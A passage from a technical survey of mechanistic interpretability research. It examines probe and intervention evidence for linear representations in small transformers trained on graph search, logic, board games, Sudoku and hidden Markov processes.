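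The last layers then merge these partial paths with the one at the final position. If the final position holds B→C→G, where G is the goal, and a register holds A→E→B, joining them at B extends the path by two steps at once. To test whether they matter, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' activations after layer 4 with activations from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and almost none at five, but a significant effect on longer ones.

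*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a six-layer transformer, with one head per layer, that relies on merging throughout. It was trained on general graphs instead of trees. For each vertex, the network stores the set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets, so the number of vertices it can search grows exponentially with depth. The evidence comes from changing attention weights and input tokens, which shows where information travels but not how the network encodes a set. The input also kept token and position in separate blocks of coordinates, so part of the linear structure was built in.

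### Looking one step ahead

When the tree model cannot reach the current node by climbing, it favours non-leaf children of the current node, because a leaf is a dead end unless it is the goal. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those that begin at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its end node and raises the logit of its start node, and each node already on the path lowers its own logit.

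Suppose every contribution in the small tree with current node 1 has size 1. The edge 3→8 adds 1 to node 3's logit and subtracts 1 from node 8's. The edge 8→5 adds 1 to node 8's logit and subtracts 1 from node 5's. The totals are +1 for node 3, 0 for nodes 6 and 8, and −1 for nodes 5 and 1, so the network favours node 3, the child that is not a leaf. If node 8 had a second child, it would tie with node 3 at +1. The heuristic works best on long paths, because trees with long paths branch less.

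### What the probes found

Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear probes for most of these intermediate results. Their F1 scores were as follows.

| Information | Where | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole edge | Its second token | 0.11 before layer 1, 1.00 after |
| The whole edge | Its first token | 0.13 before layer 1, 0.19 after |
| The goal | Path positions | 0.03 before layer 1, 1.00 after |
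| The partial path | Register tokens | 0.93 after layer 4 |
| Children of the current node | Path positions | 0.00 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5, 0.98 after layer 6 |
| Which of them are leaves | Path positions | 0.50 after layer 5, 0.96 after layer 6 |

The first token of an edge never gains much, because the second token comes later and attention in this model only goes backwards. In Lee and colleagues' terms, the high scores are evidence of formation but not of use.

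The perfect score for edges is unsurprising. If a position holds separate vectors for 8 and 5, a probe can add the evidence for each and apply a threshold that the sum exceeds only when both are present.

The score of 0.93 for partial paths is harder to interpret. A nonlinear code could be the reason, but so could the labels. For every pair of nodes, the probe had to classify whether the path contains the edge between them. Suppose that a register holds four nodes and that each node has a separate direction for each level of the path. Now take the edge 3→7 and four possible paths:

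| Path, from the bottom up | Contains 3→7? |
|---|---|
| 7, 3, 5, 9 | Yes |
| 2, 4, 7, 3 | Yes |
| 2, 3, 7, 9 | No |
| 7, 4, 5, 3 | No |

The two paths with the edge together have the same nodes at each level as the two without it, with 7 and 2 at the bottom, 3 and 4 above that, and so on. A linear probe therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so no threshold can separate them. A perfectly linear code of this kind would fail the test unless an MLP had also computed the edges. Probing for the node at each level would have been a fairer test of the hypothesis.

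Brinkmann and colleagues also took the labels for this probe from the network's own attention patterns, which were close to all-or-nothing. They recorded which tokens each register attended to and trained the probe to recover the path those tokens imply. The result therefore mainly confirms that the heads copy what they attend to.

### What causal scrubbing tests

To look for causal evidence, Brinkmann and colleagues used a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher states what each part of a network computes, then replaces that part's activation with one from another input that gives the same stated value. If the statement is right, the network should perform as well as before. In the tree model, the head in layer $\ell$ should write the node that is $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. In the small tree, the head in layer 3 writes node 3, so researchers can replace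 its output with the head's output on any other tree where node 3 is two edges above the goal.

The score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the trained model's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss from giving every token the same logit. This model's vocabulary has 35 tokens, so $L_{\text{random}}$ is $\ln 35$, or about 3.56. The score can stay high even when the loss rises several-fold. For example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.45 would still give a score of 90%.

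For paths of up to five edges, the tree model kept close to 100% of its performance, which is strong evidence that each head's output carries the predicted node and little else that matters. On longer paths, the explanation still held for the first four layers, but replacing the outputs of the last two heads made the network assign high probability to wrong answers.

Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the experiment but left unchanged what the last two heads take from the edges' second tokens and the registers. Most of the performance returned on paths of all lengths, which shows that the important contributions come from those positions. Because those contributions were not altered, the experiment does not test whether they amount to merging paths and looking one step ahead. The account of the last two layers is therefore weaker than that of the first four.

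None of these experiments tests for a linear code. Redwood Research says that a hypothesis of this kind does not specify how to translate a value into an activation. Causal scrubbing tests only whether inputs with the same value are interchangeable. If the layer-3 head encoded node 3 in a form that only a complicated nonlinear function could decode, swapping its output between two trees that share node 3 would still make no difference. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that the method tends not to compare a network's internal states directly with the proposed explanation.

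Causal scrubbing can test a linear code if the hypothesis specifies one. Redwood Research did this with a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They hypothesized, in part, that one head writes the proportion of opening parentheses along a particular direction, and the test replaced the rest of that head's output with output from other inputs. The full hypothesis recovered 72% of the performance, but it also made several other claims, so the shortfall is not specific evidence against the claim about the direction.

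The method can also show that an explanation is too simple. When Redwood Research applied it to induction heads in a two-layer language model, the standard account recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised account, which allowed the heads to match three consecutive tokens instead of one and included some other changes, recovered 86%.

### Where a nonlinear code could have appeared

Studying the parts of the tree model that copy nodes was unlikely to reveal a nonlinear code, whereas studying the MLPs could have, because each layer's MLP can rewrite a node's vector before the next head uses it. Brinkmann and colleagues checked the heads in layers 1 and 2 against the weights, but the MLPs made the same analysis intractable for later layers.

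The climb also has to stop once a head has found the child of the current node. Later heads then no longer act as deduction heads, but the weight analysis does not explain what stops them. Stopping depends on comparing the path found so far with the current node, and merging two partial paths requires a similar comparison to find the node they share. A network might represent the result of either comparison in a form that no linear probe can read.

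A direct test of the node codes would change only one node. In the small tree, one could subtract the vector for 8 at the final position after layer 2 and add the vector for 6. If the network uses a linear code, the layer-3 head should then attend to the edge 1→6 and copy 1 instead of 3. The experiments on the tree model replaced the outputs of whole heads or the activations at whole positions, so they cannot show whether the network uses a linear code.

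### A circuit that rearranges symbols

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, came closer to such a test. They studied a transformer with a two-layer encoder, which processes the prompt, and a two-layer decoder, which produces the answer. The prompt assigns colours to symbols, such as A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and gives an example of a function, such as "B S D = pink blue pink". Here S outputs the colours of the third, first and third symbols, in that order, so the answer to "A S B" is blue, red, blue. The network got 94% of new problems right.

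The attention heads attach a place to each colour. In the question, A is first and B is third, so red gets "first" and blue gets "third". In the example, pink gets "third" and blue gets "first". The example's first colour is pink, which has the place "third", so the decoder produces the first colour of the answer by attending to the question's "third" colour, blue. When Tang and colleagues reduced the heads' outputs to two dimensions, the points clustered by place.

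They then swapped the position vectors of A and B in the input to the first of these heads, leaving the symbols unchanged. The decoder's attention moved from red to blue, as predicted, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling the positions did not produce this systematic shift. The effect on the answers was only partial because other heads do similar work. The network adds position vectors to token vectors at its input, so the architecture guarantees the two are separable there, but the experiment shows that later heads respond to the position component as the proposed algorithm requires.

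Linear probes trained to identify which function the network was applying performed at chance everywhere. The circuit does not need to represent the function as a whole, so the probes could fail even without a nonlinear code. Each colour in the example carries its own place, and the decoder handles the colours one at a time. As with the rule for knights in Smith's chess example, the network can follow a rule without having a feature for it. However, the probes alone cannot rule out a nonlinear code, and Tang and colleagues analysed only the attention heads.

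### A circuit that checks logical formulas

Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable. A formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not y", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network was right 99.76% of the time on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables.

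The first layer collects the two parts of each clause at one position. Palumbo and colleagues calculated one fixed vector for every possible clause and matched each activation to the fixed vector with the highest cosine similarity. This is a linear probe, because the match depends only on dot products with fixed vectors. Its only errors on the test set came from often confusing "x or y" with "y or x", which mean the same thing. When they replaced the first layer's output with the fixed vectors, the final answer changed for about 4% of formulas. This is better evidence than the tree model provides that the rest of the network uses the representation, because the replacement sets the vector that represents each clause as well as which clause is represented. It shows that a clause contributes nearly the same usable vector whatever the other clauses are.

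A linear probe cannot detect satisfiability itself if the second layer's attention simply adds up the clause vectors. The four clauses "x or z", "x or not z", "not x or z" and "not x or not z" cannot all be true, and the same holds with y in place of x. If these two formulas exchange their last two clauses, both become satisfiable, one with x true and y false, the other with x false and y true. The total of the clause vectors over the two formulas stays the same, so no linear probe can separate the satisfiable pair from the unsatisfiable pair.

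The MLP solves this problem by testing assignments. A neuron can easily check one assignment from the sum by counting the clauses that the assignment makes false and activating only if there are none. Palumbo and colleagues found 34 neurons that matter, most of which respond to several of the 32 possible assignments. All 34 raise the logit for "satisfiable", so the answer lies along a direction after the MLP.

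Their descriptions of these neurons are less exact than those of the clauses. When they described each neuron as active if any of a set of assignments works, at least one of the 34 descriptions was wrong for about 31% of formulas. Decision trees, which allow more complicated rules, reduced this to 18%. Replacing the neurons with the simpler descriptions still changed only 0.3% of the answers, compared with 1.3% for the decision trees. Both replacements had to make the active neurons strongly active. Without that boost, the answer changed for 13% of formulas with the simpler descriptions and 25% with the decision trees, so describing each neuron as only on or off leaves out something the network uses.

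## Probes and interventions in models of board games and puzzles

A transformer that predicts legal moves in a board game receives only the list of moves so far. It has to work out where the pieces are, or find a shortcut that gives legal moves without doing so. A short program can compute the true position after every move, so researchers have exact labels for their probes. In this work, they guessed what the network stores first and looked for the circuit later. Their first guess for Othello was slightly wrong, and for a while the network looked like a clear counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

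### Othello in black and white

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and all trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in one game, so the list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

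Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised the games, they trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

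They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small MLPs, were wrong only 1.7% of the time after the seventh layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation seemed "nonlinear in an essential way".

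*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the activations. But on the untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves, the nonlinear probes had an error rate of about 25%. Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the information the probes had found. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output changed for one square, and repeated this at every layer from the fourth on. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. Edits to positions that no legal game can reach worked just as well.

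### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and compared the two sets of labels at each layer:

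| Layer | Accuracy for black, white or empty | Accuracy for mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

The difference comes from the XOR problem. Let $u$ be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $p$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then

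$$\text{colour} = u \cdot p$$

with +1 for black. If the network stores $u$ and $p$ along separate directions, no linear probe can recover their product, but a nonlinear probe can. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a linear probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. The probes for black and white did about that well.

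Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to edit the network's representation of the board. They added a multiple of the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a given square to the residual stream at each layer. After they flipped a disc this way, the network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. After they erased a disc, it averaged 0.02 errors. The vector for "mine" has to turn a disc black when black is to move and white when white is to move, which a fixed direction for black could not do.

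The network encodes colour nonlinearly and ownership linearly. The description in terms of ownership is more useful because it also explains why the code for colour is nonlinear.

### How the network computes the board, and when it uses it

Whether a square is empty is easy to represent linearly. A square is occupied if its token appears anywhere in the list of moves, and attention heads in the first layer copy those tokens to later positions. Nanda and colleagues multiplied out the heads' weights and compared the vector the heads write for each move with the probe's direction for "empty" at that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, so the two were close to opposite. Before the first MLP, the probe could already separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

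Other heads attend only to every second move, so they collect either the current player's moves or the opponent's. This is enough to record who placed each disc, and the 90.8% accuracy after one layer may reflect little more than that. Flips are harder to track because whether a move flips a disc depends on the rest of the board at the time, so a linear code for them is stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe for which discs the latest move had flipped reached an F1 score of 0.97. Subtracting the probe's direction for one flipped disc reduced the errors on the corresponding altered board from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses this information too, though the edit was less reliable than those for ownership.

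A network can also contain a linear code for the board without using it. Hazineh and colleagues trained single-layer networks, the smallest of which still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from these networks about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network. But editing the activations to represent a different board did not change the predictions to match. A network with four layers and one head per layer did respond to such edits. In the eight-layer network, edits to one layer at a time worked best in the middle layers and early in the game, and edits to the last two layers had no effect, even though probe accuracy peaked there. In the terms used earlier, the last layers show formation but no sign of use. They may hold a board that earlier layers have already finished using.

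Late in the game, the network seems to have another way of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to each layer and found that, from about move 30 on, the predicted moves sometimes became correct in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first got all 64 squares right. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. But editing the linear board still worked in this phase, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably combines several circuits, only one of which includes the linear board.

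### A collection of local rules

Evidence from individual neurons suggests that OthelloGPT uses rough rules about particular squares, rather than first working out the whole board and then applying the rules of Othello to it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second-layer neuron that earlier researchers had found. If the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who has just moved. The rule does not depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

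Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

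They then picked one such line for each square and switched off the neurons that respond to it. Excluding squares near the centre, where the method worked less well, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that line made the move legal, but in only 8% of those where a different line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees predict, but in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the rules describe only part of the mechanism.

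This challenges the idea that the network has learned a compact version of the game's rules, but it weakens the claim about linear codes much less. Singh and colleagues got equally good trees when they replaced the true board with readings from the linear probes, so those readings are enough to predict many neurons. A direction also suits a network of fallible rules, because each rule can add a small amount of evidence for or against "mine" and these contributions sum.

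### Structure shared between the directions

A linear probe for the Othello board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have anything in common. Their probe gives each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ and each state $c$ a vector $f_c$. It converts the activation linearly into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination as

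$$r_s^\top B f_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 58% as many parameters as the ordinary probe. A standard low-rank approximation of the 192 directions, with about the same number of parameters, reached only 85%. The probe had no information about the board's layout, but about 60% of the squares it placed closest together were neighbours on the board, more than in two control experiments.

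For each square and state, the score is still a linear function of the activation, so this result is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. It also suggests that the 192 directions share some structure. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network builds the board from separate vectors for squares and states.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello to test how far the mine-and-yours labels generalise. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost discs in a trapped line, and in another it removes trapped discs from the board. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for each variant. In networks trained on two games at once, vectors from one game's probes could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as that game's own vectors. The result also does not seem to depend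 on one architecture. Chawla and colleagues cite as a replication *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which retested the idea on models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5.

One of their networks learned ordinary Othello together with a copy in which the squares had scrambled names. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine of only 0.03, but applying a single rotation to one set at each layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled probes. So the network has two copies of the same arrangement of directions, and "this disc is mine" has a different direction in each. Under the strictest reading of the hypothesis, where a feature always adds the same vector, the two directions would count as two features.

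### Chess, mazes and human play

All the Othello networks described so far learned from random games. Li and colleagues also trained one on about 140,000 games between human players, and even nonlinear probes were wrong at least 9.4% of the time on it. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the linear methods worked poorly on that network too. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Vafa and colleagues later found that a network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board.

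Karvonen suspected that the dataset was too small, and trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, written out character by character. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible contents a square had with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for untrained networks. Karvonen used separate probes for white's moves and black's moves. Within each group, colour determines ownership, so using separate probes has the same effect as relabelling the pieces by owner.

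To test whether the network uses the vector for a piece, Karvonen subtracted it when the network was about to move that piece. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 92%. It also made the probe's readings for some other pieces less distinct, so its effect was not limited to the removed piece. Training on human data therefore does not rule out a linear code for the board, at least when there is enough data. Kniazev and Fijalkow mention a maze-solving transformer as another example. In all these cases, the network has a linear feature for each cell.

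### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

Kniazev and Fijalkow expected the same in their Sudoku network and did not find it. They had trained it on the steps a solver took on 2.7 million puzzles, including wrong guesses that the solver later took back. It completed 97.5% of new puzzles correctly. They probed its activations at the token that ends the list of given digits, and tried three kinds of label:

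| Label | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | About 80% |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Does this row, column or box already contain this digit? | 243 | 100% |

The last two are closely related. Take the top-left cell and the digit 5. Let $R$, $C$ and $B$ be 1 if there is already a 5 in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 if not. An empty cell can take a 5 only if all three are 0, so a linear probe can use the score

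$$\tfrac12 - R - C - B$$

which is positive in exactly that case.

The 243 facts about which digits appear in each row, column and box do not always determine the digit in a particular cell. Suppose row 1 begins with 5 and 7, and row 4 begins with 7 and 5. Swapping the two digits in each row changes the top-left cell from 5 to 7, but every row, column and box still contains the same digits, so no probe could detect the change from those facts. The low score for cell contents is therefore weak evidence of a nonlinear code. The network may not store the contents at this position at all, since it can look them up by attending to the original tokens. The probes may have reached 80% because the digit in a filled cell always appears in its row, column and box, which often leaves only a few possibilities.

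The angles between the probes help to decide whether the network stores 729 facts about cells or 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes, which perfect accuracy alone doesn't show. Suppose the row, column and box facts for one digit have orthogonal directions of equal length. The probe for a cell then points along $-(r + c + b)$, where $r$, $c$ and $b$ are the directions for its row, column and box. The vectors for two cells that share only a row have one of three terms in common, so their cosine should be 1/3. It should be 2/3 for two cells that share a row and a box, and 0 for unrelated cells. In the sixth layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33, 0.65 and −0.02, which there would be no reason to expect if each cell had its own separate direction.

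As the network filled in the grid, the yes-or-no predictions of the probes for rows, columns and boxes became less accurate, until they were almost never all correct. But in the middle layers, the probes still almost perfectly ranked the digits that were present above those that were absent. The directions stayed the same while the best threshold changed, so a claim about linear readability depends on the set of inputs.

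### From facts to a forced move

To test whether the network uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 positions and recorded the activations before and after the next digit was placed. They then patched the first activation using the second as the source, summing three of the single-direction patches described earlier, one along each probe direction for that digit in the cell's row, column and box. If the network uses the directions, it should then treat the digit as already present and avoid placing it. Patching a middle layer lowered the digit's logit by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and changed the network's top choice in more than 99% of cases. In about three quarters of those cases, the new choice was a valid placement on the original grid.

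The fall in the logit is more convincing evidence than the change of top choice, because a Sudoku position often has several correct next moves and the solver picked among them at random, so a small effect can be enough to change the top choice. Some of the patches' effect may also come from disturbing the network in general. Probes trained on the first three layers did not work in later ones, and Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the code first appears in the fourth. Yet patches in the three earliest layers they tested still lowered the logit by 9 to 15 and changed the top choice at least 95% of the time. Patches along random directions, or for a different digit, would show how much of the effect comes from general disturbance.

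The attention heads provide separate evidence. Some heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one box, or to a group of three rows or columns. They lower the logits for digits already in that area and raise them for digits that are missing. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of three such heads with its average, the logits for illegal placements rose by 0.9 to 1.7 in each head's own area and fell slightly in a comparable area elsewhere.

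The final step takes place in the last MLP. A cell is forced when only one digit can go there, and 91 neurons detect this, one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten. When a cell is forced, its neuron raises the logits of all nine digits there by about the same amount. The neuron doesn't need to distinguish the correct digit from the others, because in 98.8% of forced cells that digit already had the highest logit of the nine. Kniazev and Fijalkow took grids with two forced cells and replaced the activation of one cell's neuron with its average. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 in that cell and rose by 0.7 in the other.

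These neurons reveal another linear feature. Suppose that, apart from the right digit, only 2 and 3 are still in question for some cell. The cell is forced if its row contains a 2 and its column a 3, or the reverse. It is not forced if the row and column both contain a 2 and neither contains a 3, or if both contain a 3 and neither a 2. Together, the two forced cases involve the same four facts as the two unforced ones, so no linear function of the row, column and box facts can separate them. A neuron in the last MLP can only take a dot product with the normalised stream and then apply something like a threshold. So unless the normalisation does part of the computation, earlier layers must have computed whether the cell is forced, or something close to it, and written the result along a direction.

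### The objection that researchers choose labels to fit

In both Othello and Sudoku, the first linear probes failed, and the researchers changed the labels until some probes succeeded. A critic can object that this makes the linear representation hypothesis impossible to refute, because a defender can always explain a failed probe by claiming that the network uses some other feature. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn against projecting preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose output is the square of a distance, which could be described as either a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for its square.

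The objection is correct if researchers may define a label as any weighted sum of activations, because every such sum is then a linear feature. But the labels here come from the rules of the games, and the researchers reported two sets of labels for Othello and three for Sudoku. That is too few attempts to reach 99% accuracy on thousands of new positions by luck. The claim that the Othello network stores black and white linearly remains false despite later successes. In their survey, Lee and colleagues use the Othello case to argue that a claim about linearity should name its feature, because the general claim can't be falsified but claims about specific features can.

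Interventions test the chosen label only partly independently of the probe, although they are usually defended as an independent test. Li and colleagues edited activations using a nonlinear probe for black and white, and their edits worked almost as well as those using "mine" and "yours". Successful edits alone therefore don't show which description is right. The better argument for "mine" and "yours" is that one fixed vector is enough whichever player is to move.

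The weights give a more independent check because they don't depend on a probe's training. The Othello heads that attend to every second move separate the current player's moves from the opponent's, rather than black's from white's. In the Sudoku network, the unembedding vectors for two placements of the same digit have a cosine of 0.2 if the cells share a row, 0.37 if they share a row and a box, and close to zero if they are unrelated. The network's output matrix therefore groups placements by row, column and box, as the successful probes do.

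New networks are another good test, because researchers can choose the labels before examining them. Chawla and colleagues applied the labels "mine" and "yours" from ordinary Othello to networks trained on games with different rules, and the labels still worked. The broader expectation that a network stores a board cell by cell failed in Sudoku.

These results do not make the strong version of the hypothesis testable in these networks. If every label tried gives poor results, the network may represent the feature nonlinearly or not represent it at all, as with the contents of Sudoku cells. Training a nonlinear probe on the same labels would help to distinguish these cases, provided that the probe does poorly on an untrained network. In Othello, this test found a nonlinear code for colour, and researchers needed a better label to explain it.

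## Models trained on data with known hidden states

For both Othello and Sudoku, researchers first guessed wrongly how the network represents the board. They can avoid much of this guesswork by designing the training data. If a random process with hidden states generates the data, probability theory determines what an ideal predictor has to keep track of, so researchers can compute a probe's labels from the data before looking at the network.

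### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov process has a fixed set of states. At each step, it moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. It also emits a token, with probabilities that depend on that transition. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can calculate how likely each state is, given the tokens so far. The resulting list of state probabilities is called the belief state, and it contains all the information the past tokens provide about future ones.

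Take a process with states 1 and 2. At each step it switches state with probability 0.1 and then emits a token. In state 1 the token is A with probability 0.8 and otherwise B, and in state 2 it is A with probability 0.2. The matrix for the token A gives the probability of moving from the row's state to the column's state and emitting A:

$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

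If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row, Bayes' rule gives the belief after seeing an A as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(A)}}{\text{sum of the entries of } \eta\,T^{(A)}}$$

If the belief starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the product is $(0.40, 0.10)$. Its entries add up to 0.5, the probability of seeing an A, and dividing by this gives the new belief, $(0.8, 0.2)$. After a second A, the product is $(0.592, 0.052)$ and the belief becomes $(0.92, 0.08)$.

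The first A raised the probability of state 1 by 0.30 and the second by only 0.12. A token's effect depends on the tokens before it, so the update is nonlinear. The next-token probability, however, is linear in the belief. If $b$ is the probability of state 1, the next token is A with probability $0.26 + 0.48b$.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05, then emits the token that belongs to its new state 85% of the time. A belief about the three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The generalization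 of this triangle to any number of states is called a simplex. Each token updates the belief by a rule that maps the triangle into part of itself, and repeating these updates produces a fractal, a pattern that recurs at ever smaller scales.

The transformer had four layers with one head each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues ran it on every possible input sequence, calculated the exact belief for each, and fitted a linear regression

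$$b \approx Wa + c$$

from the activation $a$ just before the unembedding to the belief $b$. A map of this kind, linear apart from a constant, is called affine. The regression's output reproduced the fractal in considerable detail.

A regression with 64 input variables might find a pattern that isn't there. Several controls tested for this. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs still produced the fractal on the other 80%. With the beliefs shuffled among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also sharpened gradually during training.

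The architecture did not guarantee this result. Softmax requires the differences between log probabilities to be linear in the final vector, but beliefs are linear in the probabilities themselves, and taking logarithms bends the triangle of beliefs. The network has 64 dimensions, so it can represent both linearly.

A belief about three states takes up a plane. This supports the version of the linear representation hypothesis that allows features to occupy subspaces, but not the version that gives each feature a single direction. In general, a belief about n states needs n − 1 dimensions, so a single direction is enough only when there are two states. Unlike the circles in modular addition, these planes have directions along which a larger projection means more of something, in this case a higher probability for one state. The probabilities still aren't independent features, because raising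 one lowers the total of the others.

### Different beliefs with the same prediction

In Mess3, the probabilities of the three next tokens determine the belief exactly, so a network that represented only its next-token prediction could show the same fractal. To distinguish representing beliefs from representing only these predictions, Shai and colleagues used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a good predictor still has to retain the first bit because it determines whether the third will match the second. The two possible first bits therefore lead to different beliefs but identical next-token predictions. The process has five hidden states and 36 distinct beliefs.

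Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations for every pair of beliefs. The distances between the true beliefs explained these measurements well ($R^2 = 0.95$), while the distances between next-token predictions did not ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network thus kept information it would need only for later tokens.

However, the regression worked only on the activations from all layers joined into one long vector. It did poorly on the last layer alone, as expected, because that layer needs only the next token's probabilities. It also did poorly on each of the other layers alone, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. No head or MLP takes its input from all layers at once, though heads at different depths can each pick up part of the belief for use at later positions. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many input variables. The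 result is good evidence that the network keeps the belief, but weaker evidence that it stores the belief in a form one component could read linearly.

The task does not require a linear code. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. If trained networks do represent them linearly, it must be because of how gradient descent finds solutions.

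### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule works one token at a time, with each belief computed from the last, but an attention layer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention can do instead. It can start from the long-run average belief $\pi$ and add a separate correction for each token, calculated as if the observer had seen no other token:

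$$r = \pi + \sum_{n \ge 0} (b_{z_n} - \pi)\,T^n$$

Here $z_n$ is the token $n$ steps back, $b_z$ is the belief after seeing only the token $z$, and $T$ is the matrix of probabilities for moving between states. In the two-state example, each step back multiplies a correction by 0.8. The latest token raises or lowers the probability of state 1 by 0.30, and the one before it by 0.24. For A followed by B, this gives $0.5 + 0.24 - 0.30 = 0.44$, close to the exact 0.42. For A followed by A, it gives 1.04, which is too large to be a probability.

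Piotrowski and colleagues found this scheme in one-layer transformers trained on variants of Mess3. The vectors that the head copied from the three tokens pointed towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present, and they fell with distance by about the predicted factor, $1-3x$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each other state. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of separate corrections, and the MLP then transformed it into the fractal of the exact beliefs. As in modular addition, attention adds up one vector per token and the MLP computes the interactions between them.

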